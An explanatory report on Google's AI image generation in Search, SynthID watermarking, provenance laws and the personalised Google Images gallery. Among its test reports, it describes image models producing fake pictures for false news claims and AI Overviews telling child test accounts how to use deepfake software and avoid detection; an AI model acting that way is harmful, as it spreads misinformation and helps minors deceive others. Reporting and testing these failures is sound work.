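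Google's documents are inconsistent about text rendering. In the launch post, Google promises "legible in-image text rendering". In the model card, it recommends Lite for "clear text for posters and intricate diagrams" but acknowledges the trouble with small text a few lines later. In Willison's picture, Lite spelled "BANDSTAND", "ACORN FAIR" and "HAM RADIO MEET" correctly but failed on the two festival banners, so larger lettering can go wrong too.

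The card for Nano Banana 2 lists almost the same weaknesses, so comparing the lists doesn't show how much worse Lite is. But the Nano Banana 2 card also says that the blurring often happens in pictures at the 1K size. Developers can request larger pictures from Nano Banana 2, but 1K is the largest size available with Lite.

Google gives January 2025 as Lite's knowledge cutoff, meaning the model's training data includes little or nothing about later events. If a user asks it to "create a poster of the team that won the 2026 World Cup," Lite on its own could only guess at the winner, and it might produce a convincing poster of the wrong team.

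One remedy is grounding, which lets a model look up information while generating an image. Nano Banana 2 can use both web pages and pictures from Google Search. Google lists grounding in Search as "Not supported" for the developer version of Lite, so that version can use neither.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) gives Nano Banana 2 a score of 1114 for factual infographics when it can use thinking and search, and 1074 when it can't. That gap corresponds to a 56% win rate for the version with thinking and search. On overall preference, they raise the score by only six points, which is within the margin of error. So looking things up seems to improve pictures that depend on facts, and to do little for the rest. But Google turned on thinking and search together in this test, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking.

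Developers also pay for grounding, at 1.4 cents per search after the first 5,000 each month, which are free. One paid search would add about 40% to the price of a picture from Lite. Google owns the search engine, so its own cost is presumably much lower.

The missing feature may matter less in AI Overviews than it does for developers, because the Gemini model that writes an overview already reads web pages. It could look up the winner of the World Cup and put the team's name and shirt color into the description that it sends to Lite, so Lite wouldn't need its own information about the tournament. A description could convey "white shirts with a blue stripe", but not the exact pattern of a kit that first appeared in 2026. For that, Search would need to give Lite a photograph. Lite accepts up to 14 pictures as input, but Google's claim that it makes pictures in AI Overviews "completely from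 scratch" suggests that Search doesn't do this.

Google hasn't said whether AI Overviews look up facts before generating an image. Anyone with access could get some idea by asking for several posters about events after January 2025 without naming the winners. If the posters consistently showed the right winners, either Search would be supplying the facts or Google would have replaced Lite with a model trained on more recent data.

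## Content limits, watermarks and labels

Google can try to stop harmful pictures by keeping material out of the training data, training the model to refuse, and checking both the user's request and the finished picture. It marks the pictures that get through so that software can recognise them as AI-made. The company has published a good deal about the marks but much less about the checks, especially those in AI Overviews. The best evidence on the checks comes from Google's documents on Lite, the model most likely behind the feature, and from what happened when Google put similar models into other products.

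### From training data to finished picture

The model card for Lite lists the safeguards in roughly the order they act, starting with dataset filtering, in which Google removes unwanted material before training. Filtering makes some harmful pictures harder to produce but can't prevent all of them, because a model can combine harmless things it has learned. If Lite has learned to draw bridges and explosions, it can draw a bridge blowing up.

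Google DeepMind then lists several kinds of training. "Conditional pre-training" usually means labelling training examples, for instance as safe or unsafe, so that developers can later steer the model towards safe outputs. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from sample requests paired with good responses, some of which may be refusals. In reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback, people and other software rate the model's responses, and training makes highly rated ones more likely.

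After a model is trained, software in the product can check each request before the model generates an image, and check the image before the user sees it. Each check catches problems the other would miss. "Draw a beach party" is a harmless request, but if the resulting image contains nudity, only a check on the image will find it. A fake photo of a flooded polling station may look innocent, so a filter would have to detect the problem from the request. Google hasn't published which of these checks AI Overviews use, or how strict they are.

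Before Lite's release, specialist teams tried to make it violate Google's policies (red teaming). Evaluators from outside the development team also assessed it. The card lists these tests but gives no results, so outsiders can't tell how often Lite violated the policies.

### What Google's policies bar

The safety policies for Lite aim to prevent the model from producing:

- child sexual abuse material
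- hate speech
- dangerous content, such as the promotion of suicide
- harassment, such as encouraging violence against people
- sexually explicit content
- medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus.

This list omits false news, which Google covers in a separate document, the Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy. In that policy, Google tells users to avoid "misinformation, misrepresentation or misleading activities", according to an AFP story in The Straits Times, *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash* (2026). The rule is hard to enforce with a filter. Software can often recognise nudity from the picture alone, but a picture of a flooded town is only misinformation if someone passes it off as real.

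Under the same policy, whether a picture of a real person is allowed depends mostly on the user's intent. The policy forbids deceptive impersonation and violations of privacy, but it doesn't ban all pictures of real people. Google's rules for public figures may be stricter in some products. In November 2025, The Verge reported in *Google’s Nano Banana Pro generates excellent conspiracy fuel* that the Gemini app had no official list of banned content but prohibited pictures of "real-world figures like the president".

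AI Overviews don't seem to refuse every request that names a person, since Hobson and Schwartz both got their drawings of Wil Reynolds. He is known within the search industry, but their results don't show what would happen with a request to draw a president.

The policy bars users from violating intellectual property rights but doesn't name any characters. Whether an image of a copyrighted character infringes copyright can depend on the country and on what the user does with it. Google hasn't explained how AI Overviews handle requests for such images.

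### How SynthID marks a picture

SynthID is Google's invisible watermark. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of two neural networks. The encoder changes the pixels of a finished picture very slightly, and the decoder scores how strongly any picture seems to contain that change.

The encoder adds the watermark to finished pictures, so Google can use it with any image model. Gowal and colleagues write that the encoder marks all of Google's AI-generated imagery, and Google DeepMind describes the watermark as "Always On" for developers who use Lite. A generated image of a capybara in an AI Overview therefore almost certainly has the watermark.

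In simplified form, training looks for the encoder f and decoder g that minimise the average of:

error(g(t(f(x))), "marked") + error(g(t(x)), "unmarked"), while d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is a picture and t is a random everyday alteration, such as compression or resizing. The first term penalises the decoder for missing a watermark, and the second for detecting one that isn't there. The function d measures how different two pictures look, and ε is the largest difference allowed, which keeps the watermark invisible.

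These aims conflict because a stronger signal is easier to detect but also easier to see. During development, team members looked at marked and unmarked versions side by side and tried to pick out the marked one. They wanted to be right only about half the time, as if they were guessing. They also paid close attention to pictures with little detail to hide a signal in, including logos, sparse drawings and black-and-white images, some of which people might ask a search engine to draw.

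Google chooses the threshold score above which the detector counts a picture as marked. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more marked pictures. In their main test, Gowal and colleagues set it so that about one unmarked picture in 1,000 would trigger a false alarm. They applied 30 kinds of ordinary alteration to 10,000 photographs. The detector found 99.98% of the marked pictures on average, and 99.72% when every alteration was at its most severe. The next best system found about 83% at that severity.

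These are very good results, but Google ran the test itself, on a variant called SynthID-O that it offers to partners. The version in Google's own products may perform differently. The test also used photographs, so it provides weaker evidence about simple drawings. It measured accidental damage from everyday use. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that perfect security against deliberate tampering is impossible and that they aimed to make such tampering difficult and expensive.

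### What a detection proves

Even a very accurate detector can be wrong about many of the pictures it flags if marked pictures are rare among the ones it checks. Suppose it finds 99.7% of marked pictures and wrongly flags 0.1% of unmarked ones. These rates are illustrative but close to SynthID-O's results. The table applies them to 100,000 pictures.

| Pictures with a real mark | Correct detections | False alarms | Share of detections that are correct |
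|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (10%) | 9,970 | 90 | 99% |
| 1,000 (1%) | 997 | 99 | 91% |
| 100 (0.1%) | about 100 | about 100 | 50% |

The detector is equally accurate in every row, but the last row has so many unmarked pictures that even a tiny error rate produces as many false alarms as correct detections.

Someone who checks a picture because it looks suspicious is probably closer to the top row, so a detection is strong evidence. A company that scans everything on the web might be closer to the bottom row. Gowal and colleagues expect such mass checking to become common, which is one reason to want a much lower false alarm rate.

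A clean result is much weaker evidence, because many AI models don't use SynthID. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 suspicious pictures are AI-made, and that 200 of those 500 (40%) come from models that use the watermark. The detector would find about 199 of the 200. About 800 pictures would come back clean, but about 300 of them would still be AI-made, so a clean result would only lower the chance that a picture is AI-made from 50% to about 38%.

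### Content Credentials and lost metadata

Lite also supports Content Credentials, at least for developers. This standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A credential is a record attached to the image file that can state which tool made the image and how people later edited it. The tool signs the record cryptographically, so software can tell if someone has changed the record.

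A credential gives a user more information than SynthID's yes-or-no result. It could show that a photo came from a camera and that an editor then used AI to replace the sky, while a watermark detector might only detect that AI had been involved.

The record can be lost because it is stored beside the pixels in the file. Websites often make a smaller copy of an uploaded picture to save space and may leave out the metadata, sometimes deliberately to protect the user's privacy. A screenshot also loses the metadata, because it creates a new file from what is on the screen. Gowal and colleagues note that metadata often disappears by accident. A missing credential therefore proves very little about where an image came from, especially since most genuine photographs don't have one either.

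SynthID is more likely to survive such copying because the signal is in the pixels. Using it with Content Credentials gives Google a detailed record when the file is intact and a simpler signal when it isn't. But Google hasn't confirmed that pictures in AI Overviews come with Content Credentials.

### What users see and where they can check

Neither Google nor the reporters who tried the feature have described a visible label on the pictures in AI Overviews. The user has just asked for the picture and sees it inside an AI answer, so confusion is unlikely at that point. It becomes more likely once someone saves the picture and sends it to a friend, who sees only the capybara. (Labels matter more for pictures that nobody requested, as in the August recipe test.)

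AI Overviews often carry a general warning that AI can make mistakes, but researchers at the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that it doesn't always appear. Even when the warning appears, it may not help much. Emily Black, a computer scientist at New York University, told Hong (2026) that such warnings often fail to stop people from following harmful advice (*Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout*). Her research is about text, so a clear label on a picture might work better.

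The friend could check the capybara image for SynthID in several places. Google added image checks to its Gemini app in November 2025 (Kohli and Richardson, 2025, *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*). In May 2026 it expanded its checks for both SynthID and Content Credentials across products including Search and Chrome (Tarre, 2026, *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*). In Search, people can run the check through Google Lens.

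A separate website, the SynthID Detector, has also been available since early October 2026. Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, presents it as a way to identify media from Google's AI and its partners' tools. Anyone who signs in can upload an image, a video or a sound file. The site reports either "Watermark detected" or "Watermark not detected", as Rijo (2026) explains in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*. The site limits the number of checks per day and bans bulk checking by software. Google deletes the upload after giving the result but keeps a kind of fingerprint of it for 24 hours.

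The site detects marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao. Romero (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* that support for Apple's models is due "soon". Google tells users that the site is not a general AI detector and that finding no mark doesn't rule out AI. It also acknowledges that false alarms occur, though very rarely, but Rijo found no published accuracy rates.

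### What the law requires

Two laws make some of this marking compulsory. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, requires companies that provide image generators to mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect it as artificial. The marks must be as robust and reliable as is technically feasible. A business or other organisation that uses AI to make a deepfake, a realistic fake of a real person, place or event, must disclose that it is artificial. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

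In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to give generators already on the market by August until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking duty. Lite came out in June and Nano Banana 2.1 in October, so the extra time would have applied only to Lite. The August and December dates have little direct effect on AI Overviews if Google still excludes EU countries from the feature. However, Hong describes SynthID as Google's way of complying with the Act, and Google uses the same watermark everywhere.

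California's AI Transparency Act matters more here, because people in California can use the feature. It also took effect on 2 August 2026, after the state postponed it from January. It applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. Each must:

- offer the public a free tool for checking whether its system made or altered a picture, video or sound file
- put a hidden disclosure in the content that conveys the company's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier
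- give users the option of adding a visible label.

Breaking the law can cost $5,000 per violation per day.

Google's detector fits the first duty well. Content Credentials can hold all the details required for the hidden disclosure, but a watermark has much less room. SynthID-O can carry 136 bits, or about 17 letters of plain text. That is enough for an identifier that points to a fuller record, and the Act lets a company provide the details through a link to a website. Google hasn't publicly described a visible label that users can add to pictures in AI Overviews.

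From 1 January 2027, the California law will also require large social networks, file-sharing services and search engines to check the content they distribute for standard provenance data and tell users about any they find. Where technically feasible, they must not knowingly remove that data. If platforms comply, Content Credentials should survive uploads much more often.

### The Google Earth withdrawal

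The clearest failure of Google's safeguards in 2026 happened in Google Earth, its program for exploring satellite images and 3D maps. On 30 July, Google added a "create image" tool based on Nano Banana 2. Users could zoom in on a real place and generate a new picture from Google's images of it. Google suggested using the tool to visualise history or plan a building.

Researchers who use satellite images to verify news objected at once. The Straits Times reported that AFP tried the tool on 31 July and got fake images of an Iranian nuclear site, a Syrian training camp for Islamic State fighters, a bomb crater in Russia and an explosion in Paris. AFP also got fake images of floods across Bangladesh and a migrant camp at the US–Mexico border. The filters let through some very obvious cases, but the failure rate is unknown because AFP didn't report how many prompts it tried.

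Google first defended the tool by pointing to its watermarks, writing on X that people who were unsure about an image could check it with the Gemini app or Lens. The Federation of American Scientists replied in *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* that researchers had quickly disproved this claim. It also objected that Google was leaving the checking to users, since a casual observer won't bother to check an image for a watermark.

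Google withdrew the tool later on 31 July. *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation* (Schenck, 2026) reproduces the statement in which Google acknowledged that people had shared images that "appear to violate our policies" and promised "stronger guardrails". Google added that professionals had found good uses for the tool, that all generated images had watermarks, and that other users couldn't see them in the main Google Earth view.

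The federation's objection is a good one, because an invisible watermark can help a journalist who already suspects a picture but does little to slow a fake that people share without checking. Henk van Ess, an expert in online research, raised another problem that watermarks can't solve. An official can now dismiss a genuine photo of an atrocity as AI, because people know the tool exists. If the detector found no watermark in the photo, that wouldn't refute the official, since it finds none in many AI pictures either.

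Google Earth is a different product from AI Overviews and used a different model. It started from images of a real place, which made the fakes more convincing, whereas Google says AI Overviews create pictures from scratch. The episode is therefore weak evidence about what Lite refuses. It is stronger evidence about how Google tests its products, since the company launched a tool for editing satellite images without filters that could stop a request for a fake nuclear site in Iran.

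### Tests with false news claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, has tested Nano Banana Pro more systematically. Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025), in *Google’s New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, asked the model for pictures to support 30 false claims about politicians, public health and well-known brands. It produced a picture for all 30.

Thirty requests is a small sample, but the model's true refusal rate for claims like these was probably below 10%. If it had refused 10% of such requests, it would have produced all 30 pictures only about 4% of the time (0.9^30 ≈ 0.04). That November, reporters at The Verge asked the same model for pictures of an airplane flying into the Twin Towers and of a gunman hiding at Dealey Plaza, where President Kennedy was shot, and it also did not refuse.

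Both tests used Nano Banana Pro, months before Lite existed. Lite could be stricter, and AI Overviews could have filters that the Gemini app lacks. But false news is also missing from the list of content that Lite's safety policies are meant to prevent, so there is no strong reason to expect a very different result. Typing NewsGuard's 30 requests into Google Search would test this.

Other companies have the same problem. In October 2026, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* reported that OpenAI's new image generator illustrated false claims about candidates in the US midterm elections 80% of the time. This doesn't show that OpenAI's model is safer than Google's, because the claims were different. The same month, Ahmed and Doyle (2026), who work with the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, published *Major AI Models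 Are More Willing than Ever*. They repeated their spring tests of six image generators, which were about fake election images, and found that only one company had made real safety improvements.

### The Common Sense Media assessment

Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, gave AI Overviews and AI Mode its lowest rating, "unacceptable" risk for children and teenagers, in its assessment *Google Search*. From 19 May to 1 July 2026, its researchers recorded 2,624 interactions using test accounts for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old, with Google's SafeSearch filter on. The subjects included mental health, homework, recent news and deepfakes.

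AI Mode did better than AI Overviews on most of the main measures:

| Test | AI Overviews | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a hotline or medical referral when the researchers judged it necessary | 58% | 77% |
| Did so for prompts about eating disorders | 38% | 65% |
| Rejected a question based on a false claim | about 50% | about 80% |
| Answered questions with a known answer correctly | 85–90% | 90–100% |

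The first row is based on 214 prompts for each product. The researchers chose prompts that called for help, so the 42% failure rate for AI Overviews doesn't apply to all searches, or even to all searches about mental health.

Google rejected the findings. It told McNeal (2026) that the researchers had used "a narrow set of ambiguous and contrived queries" that don't reflect how people use Search. It also pointed to its crisis hotlines and parental controls, and said it couldn't reproduce many of the responses (*Google fires back at report claiming Search's AI tools are unsafe*).

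A safety test has to concentrate on dangerous situations, even if they are rare, so these failures matter even though Google is right that the test can't show how often children meet them in ordinary use. In the history tests, 43% of repeated, identical questions got materially different answers, so a response that Google couldn't reproduce may still have appeared when the researchers asked. A child who asks the same question may get either version. Google told Common Sense Media that it had made changes to address some of the prompts, but the researchers hadn't checked those changes before publication.

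The assessment ended two weeks before Google announced image generation in AI Overviews, so it covers only written answers. If AI Mode's adults-only rule for creating images also applies in AI Overviews, the child accounts shouldn't be able to make pictures there. But in some of the 132 interactions about deepfakes and cloned voices, both products recommended deepfake software and explained how to avoid detection. They did so more consistently when the researchers presented the request as a school project. A strict filter on Google's own pictures would do little to protect a child's classmates if the written answers still explained how to make a fake with other software.

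## The personalised Google Images home page

Unlike Google's image generator, which needs a request, the new Google Images home page shows people pictures before they type anything, so Google has to guess what each person would like to see.

### The gallery and its tabs

Schwartz writes in *Google Image Search drops clean search box and adds gallery of images* that the search box above the gallery still accepts typed words, speech or a picture. Android Central's *Google Images turns 25* compares the layout to a collage and names two tabs, "Saves" and "For You", with the user's own collections beside them. "For You" is presumably the tailored gallery. The old home page had hardly any pictures, so the "wall of thumbnails" that HotHardware says the redesign replaces describes the results people got after a search.

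Someone planning a new kitchen might sign in, open Google Images and see a dark green kitchen in the gallery, perhaps because she has been searching for cabinets. If the gallery works like Google's ordinary image results, clicking the picture opens a larger view with related pictures below. She can add a word such as "oak" to the search bar to narrow them.

To keep the picture, she clicks "More" and then "Save". Google puts it in the collection she used most recently unless she clicks "Change", according to Google's *Save links, images & more*. If she was last saving hiking trails, the kitchen picture goes into that collection. Once she moves it to a collection called "Kitchen", that collection appears as a tab, so she can return to it a week later without repeating her searches.

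The tab may also offer pictures she hasn't saved, since Kellett writes that the tabs let people "continue exploring based on what inspires you". Google has had a way to do this for years. In January 2020, Engadget (2020) reported that Google would use AI to recommend websites, images and products related to a saved collection.

### What could feed the gallery

Google hasn't explained how it works out the "unique interests" behind each user's gallery, or which of them count most.

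The best guide is a help page, Google's *Manage Personalized Recommendations in Search services*. If a user turns this setting on, Google can draw on:

- profile details, such as age, gender, and home and work addresses
- things the user has liked or saved
- activity on Google's sites and apps, depending on other settings
- data from other companies' services that the user has linked to the account.

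The help page lists "curated feeds" among the things Google personalises this way, but its examples are the feeds in the Google Search and News apps. The Google Images gallery is also a curated feed, so the same setting very probably covers it.

For the kitchen planner, the most useful evidence would be her searches for cabinets, the renovation sites she opened from Search and the pictures in her "Kitchen" collection. Google was already using browsing in a similar way in 2020, when it announced that its AI would group pages people had visited into suggested collections about cooking, shopping or hobbies. Her clicks in the gallery would be another source, since Google could learn more about her taste from a click on a green kitchen than from a search for "kitchen cabinets".

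Someone with a new account has none of this history, which designers of recommendation systems call the cold-start problem. Google addresses it in the Images tab of its phone app by asking people to choose some topics when they first open the tab, according to Android Authority's *Google app's Pinterest-like 'Images' feed is now available to everyone* (2025). Reports on the desktop page mention no such step. Google may show newcomers popular pictures until it knows more about them.

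Google's promise to update the gallery "in real time" is also vague. It could mean that newly published pictures appear in the gallery quickly, or that the gallery changes as soon as the user clicks on something. Google promised less for the phone tab, for which Collada (2025) mentioned only "new images each day".

Google's help pages also partly support Engadget's suggestion in July that personal interests affect search results. Google explains that personalisation sometimes changes the order of ordinary results, but doesn't affect all of them. Two people who search for "kitchen" may therefore see different results, but Google presents this as a general feature of Search, not as part of the redesign.

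### How a feed ranks pictures

Google hasn't published how it ranks pictures in the gallery, but Pinterest has published a good deal about how it ranks its home feed, which does much the same job. Pinterest is a site where people save pictures to themed boards. The software behind large feeds like these usually picks out perhaps a few thousand promising pictures from billions, then ranks that shortlist more carefully.

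For the first stage, a neural network turns each picture into a vector, which is a list of numbers. It learns to give similar pictures similar vectors. The software represents the user's interests as vectors too, and looks for pictures whose vectors are close to them. A common measure of closeness is the dot product:

similarity(u, v) = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ

Here u stands for an interest and v for a picture. Comparing u with every picture on the web would take too long, so the software uses an index that finds most of the pictures nearest to u without checking them all.

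Real vectors have hundreds of numbers with no simple meaning, but suppose there are only two, the first for kitchens and the second for the outdoors. The kitchen planner has saved pictures of a kitchen, (1, 0), and a mountain trail, (0, 1). The simplest description of her taste is their average, (0.5, 0.5). A picture of an outdoor kitchen, at (0.8, 0.6), has a similarity of 0.7 to that average, while another indoor kitchen, at (1, 0), has only 0.5. The software would fill her gallery with outdoor kitchens, although she has never shown interest in one.

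Aditya Pal and colleagues at Pinterest dealt with this problem in their 2020 paper *PinnerSage*. Their system groups the pictures a person has interacted with and picks one typical picture to represent each group. It then searches separately for neighbours of several of these pictures. In the example, the indoor kitchen now scores 1 against her kitchen interest and the outdoor kitchen only 0.8, so she gets ordinary kitchens and ordinary trails.

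In the second stage, another model predicts what the user will do with each picture on the shortlist. The software combines those predictions into a score, for example:

score = 5 × P(save) + 1 × P(click) − 10 × P(hide)

P(save) is the predicted probability that the user saves the picture, and the other terms work the same way. The numbers 5, 1 and 10 are weights, which the company chooses. All the figures in this table are invented.

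| Picture | P(save) | P(click) | P(hide) | Score | Score if a click counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green cabinets | 4% | 10% | 0.5% | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Mountain trail | 3% | 8% | 0.2% | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Marble kitchen in a mansion | 2% | 20% | 1% | 0.20 | 0.40 |

With the original weights, the green cabinets come first and the mansion last. If the company doubles the weight of a click and leaves the predictions unchanged, the mansion moves to the top, even though the user is less likely to save it and more likely to hide it. Two companies with equally good models could therefore show the same person quite different galleries, depending on whether they wanted her to find useful ideas or to keep clicking.

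Pinterest's feed can also respond to what a person does within a session. *TransAct* (Xia et al., 2023) describes a ranking model that uses a person's 100 most recent actions and a slower-changing summary of their longer-term interests. If Google's gallery works like this, saving one picture of a green kitchen could change what the user sees the next time they load the page.

Google may do all of this differently. It has information that Pinterest lacks, above all what people type into the world's most popular search engine. Pinterest's advantage is its boards, which let its software learn that two pictures belong together when many people save both to the same board.

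### Privacy settings

Google began changing its history and personalisation settings shortly before it announced the gallery. Android Authority's *Google is giving you more control over search history and personalization* (2026) reported on 27 May that users would get two separate settings. Search Services History controls whether Google saves a person's activity in Search, Maps, Shopping and several other services. Personalized Recommendations controls whether those services use account information to tailor what they show.

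Google carries over people's earlier choices, according to its *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations*. Anyone who had allowed both saved activity and search personalisation starts with both new settings on, and anyone who had turned both off starts with both off. People who had allowed Google to save their activity but not to personalise Search start with only the history setting on. Google is making the change gradually, so some accounts may still have the old controls, mainly Web & App Activity.

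Turning off Search Services History mainly stops Google from saving the kitchen planner's new searches. Google can still use her old cabinet searches until she deletes them or they reach the automatic deletion date she has chosen, according to Google's *Find & manage Search Services History*. To stop the tailoring, she has to turn off Personalized Recommendations. Even then, Google takes account of her location, language, device and recent searches, and her collections stay where they are. Her "Kitchen" tab would probably remain, but it isn't clear what would replace the tailored gallery. Google might show everyone the same popular pictures, or go back to a mostly empty page. On its help page for Discover, the feed of articles in the Google app, Google tells users to turn on both settings, and the gallery may need both as well.

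Turning off recommendations also doesn't stop Google from using saved history for other purposes, including training generative AI models. Google says it disconnects the data from the user's account before training and keeps it for up to four years. Human reviewers may see some of it. Someone who objects to this needs to turn off Search Services History, and recommendations as well if they also object to the tailoring. Another option, "Save media", controls whether Google keeps pictures, files and recordings from searches, such as a photo of an old kitchen uploaded to Lens.

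A tailored home page can also reveal a user's interests to other people in the room, whereas the old page showed nothing personal until someone typed a query. If one partner has been secretly shopping for engagement rings, for example, the new page could show rings while the other is looking. Google warns that on a shared device, one person's history may include another's activity, so the gallery could also mix two people's interests.

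People who aren't signed in probably still get the plain search box, because Kellett tells readers to sign in to try the gallery. Google could tailor a gallery for them, since it already customises some results for signed-out users based on their earlier searches, unless they turn off the Search customization setting or browse privately. But it hasn't announced a signed-out version.

### Pinterest, Keen and the phone app

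Gizmodo and HotHardware both compare the new page to Pinterest, whose boards work much like Google's collections. Gizmodo thinks Google wants people to browse for ideas about clothes, interiors, parties and holidays, which are also among the main topics on Pinterest.

Google tried something similar in 2020, when it opened Keen, an experimental service in which people chose a topic and collected things about it while Google's software suggested more. It closed Keen four years later, according to HotHardware. Keen's failure is weak evidence about the gallery's chances, because Keen was a new product that people had to discover and learn to use. Google Images already has a large audience, and many of its users will see the gallery when they come to search.

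The Images tab in Google's phone app, which beta testers got in June 2025, five months before the general release, is a closer match. Li (2025), in *Google app rolling out Images tab on Android, iOS*, reports that the tab has an endless feed and shows which website or social app each picture comes from. Tapping a picture opens it full screen, with similar pictures underneath. Li calls the tab a visual version of Discover with "more than a few Pinterest vibes", but without Pinterest's social side.

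The desktop page and the phone tab both have a "For You" view with shortcuts to saved pictures, and they may well share the same ranking software. If so, the phone tab gives some idea of how the desktop gallery behaves, but Google hasn't confirmed a connection.

### Does the gallery narrow what people see?

Critics of personalisation have long worried about filter bubbles, in which software keeps showing people more of what they already like. The ranking method described above could easily have this effect. If the kitchen planner clicks on green cabinets, the page shows her more of them. She then clicks on those because she sees few alternatives, and the software counts these clicks as further evidence that she likes green.

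In *TransAct*, Xia and colleagues at Pinterest warn that a model that relies on all of a person's latest actions can lead them down a "rabbit hole" of similar pictures. During training, they hide a random stretch of recent activity, up to a day's worth, so that the model learns not to depend on the last few clicks. They expected a repetitive feed to drive people away in the long run, so they had a commercial reason to prevent one, as Google does.

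Research on film recommendations suggests that the effect may be small. Tien Nguyen and colleagues followed users of the film site MovieLens for their 2014 paper *Exploring the Filter Bubble*. The films the site recommended became slightly less varied over time. But the range narrowed less for people who followed the recommendations than for those who ignored them, so some of the narrowing probably came from people's own habits. This is only weak evidence about Google Images, because MovieLens recommended films rather than images and was a much simpler system than a modern feed. No published study seems to have measured the gallery itself.

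Users also want some narrowing. A person planning a kitchen is happy to see kitchens, but the narrowing becomes a nuisance when the gallery keeps showing cabinets for months after the kitchen is finished, or never shows her a style she would have preferred. She can find other images by typing something new into the search box, which is still at the top of the page.

People who use the phone tab have slightly more control because they can hide pictures they don't like. Google is also working on a tool called "Tune your feed", which lets people describe what they want to see. Rao and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Google app’s Images tab may get a major redesign*, found it in unreleased code and got it to run. When they asked for content from Android Authority, their own publication, the tool rejected the request and offered general pictures about technology and Android instead. This suggests people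 will be able to choose subjects but not specific websites, although Google could change or drop the tool before release.

### AI-made pictures from the web

The gallery draws on the web, which now contains many AI-generated pictures. These can mislead someone planning a kitchen. A generated kitchen may have a drawer that can't open because the oven door is in the way, or a stone that no quarry sells. The person planning might save the picture, show it to a builder and only then find out that nobody can build the kitchen.

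Ranking by predicted engagement could make the problem worse. An image model can produce a picture of a kitchen more striking than most real ones. If people click on that picture more often, the software will show it to more people, even if the ranking doesn't account for whether a picture is AI-generated.

The two changes Google announced in July could also interact. Someone might generate a picture of a kitchen in an AI Overview and post it on a blog, where Google's crawler finds it. The picture could then appear in a stranger's gallery like any other web image, without the real examples from Google Images that, according to Android Central, appear beneath it in the AI Overview. Google could recognise its own pictures by their SynthID watermark, but it hasn't said whether it checks for the watermark when choosing pictures for the gallery.

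There seems to be no reliable count from 2025 or 2026 of AI-made pictures in Google Images, either in search results or in the gallery. Counting them would be difficult because many AI-made pictures have no watermark.

In October 2025, Pinterest introduced settings that let users control how much AI-generated content they see, as Gizmodo notes. Neither Google nor the reporters who covered the redesign mention a similar setting for the gallery, or a label on AI-generated pictures in it.

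Users can check individual pictures with the watermark checks in Lens or with About this image, a feature that shows when Google may first have found the picture or a similar one, and which other pages use it. A photo that Google first found in 2015 can't have come from a modern image generator, but a recent date doesn't show that a picture is AI-generated, since people publish new photographs every day.

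### Other countries and phones

The gallery doesn't appear to have expanded beyond the group Google named in July. On the day of the announcement, iPhone in Canada's *Google Images Turns 25 With AI Upgrades for Creating and Browsing Visuals* (2026) reported that the page was not yet available in Canada. By late November, Google had not announced an expansion to Canada or any other country, or a version for phone browsers.

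On phones, Google is focusing on the app. The redesign that Rao and AssembleDebug found on 27 November shows saved pictures and a collection as large cards under "Curated by you", with the tailored feed below under "More inspiration". It also adds an "Ask Anything" button that opens AI Mode with a collection attached, so the kitchen planner could ask which of her saved pictures have oak worktops. When the reporters tried it, AI Mode accurately described the contents of a collection and gave sources.

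## The recipe test and the effect on websites

In August 2026, the people behind the recipe site Inspired Taste were updating their spaghetti squash recipe and searched for the dish on Google. In the AI Overview, Google's AI had illustrated the cooking steps with cartoons, although they hadn't asked for pictures. For websites that depend on visits from Google, pictures like these are probably a bigger worry than a tool that draws pictures on request, because far more people look up recipes than ask a search engine to draw.

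### The August test

Inspired Taste complained on X, probably on 13 or 14 August, since Search Engine Roundtable reported the complaint on the morning of Friday 14 August. According to Schwartz, the AI-generated image summarised how to cook the dish from start to finish.

Stein replied on Monday 17 August, calling the pictures "a small experiment we're no longer running". He added that they were not the feature Google had announced in July. He didn't say how many people had seen them, which recipes the test covered or why it had ended. Google may have ended it because of the complaint, or it may have planned a short test.

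Some of the coverage has treated the test and the July feature as the same thing. Search Engine Roundtable first presented the squash cartoons as the July feature starting to arrive, a reasonable guess before Stein had commented. Schwartz was still treating the two as one feature in November, but he had asked for the pictures he got then, so they don't show that the recipe test had resumed. Stein said only that Google was no longer running the experiment, not whether it would run another.

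About six weeks before the test, Google had made links to recipe sites more visible in AI Mode. Southern (2026), in *Google Puts Recipe Links At Top Of AI Mode Responses*, reported on 30 June that these links now appeared at the top of answers, with creator names, ratings and ingredient counts. By contrast, the August cartoons gave people a reason not to follow links from an AI Overview.

### What Inspired Taste objected to

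Inspired Taste's main objection was that Google was trying to replace the people who do the work. The site buys groceries for testing, photographs and films its recipes, and answers visitors' questions. Recipe sites usually make their money from ads on their own pages, so a reader who cooks from Google's cartoons brings them no revenue.

This objection applies to some requested pictures but not to most. Someone who asks for a drawing of a squash in a top hat isn't looking for a recipe, so no recipe site loses a visit, though an illustrator or a stock photographer might lose a sale. But if someone asks Google to "create an illustrated guide to cooking spaghetti squash", the result competes with the recipe as directly as the August cartoons did.

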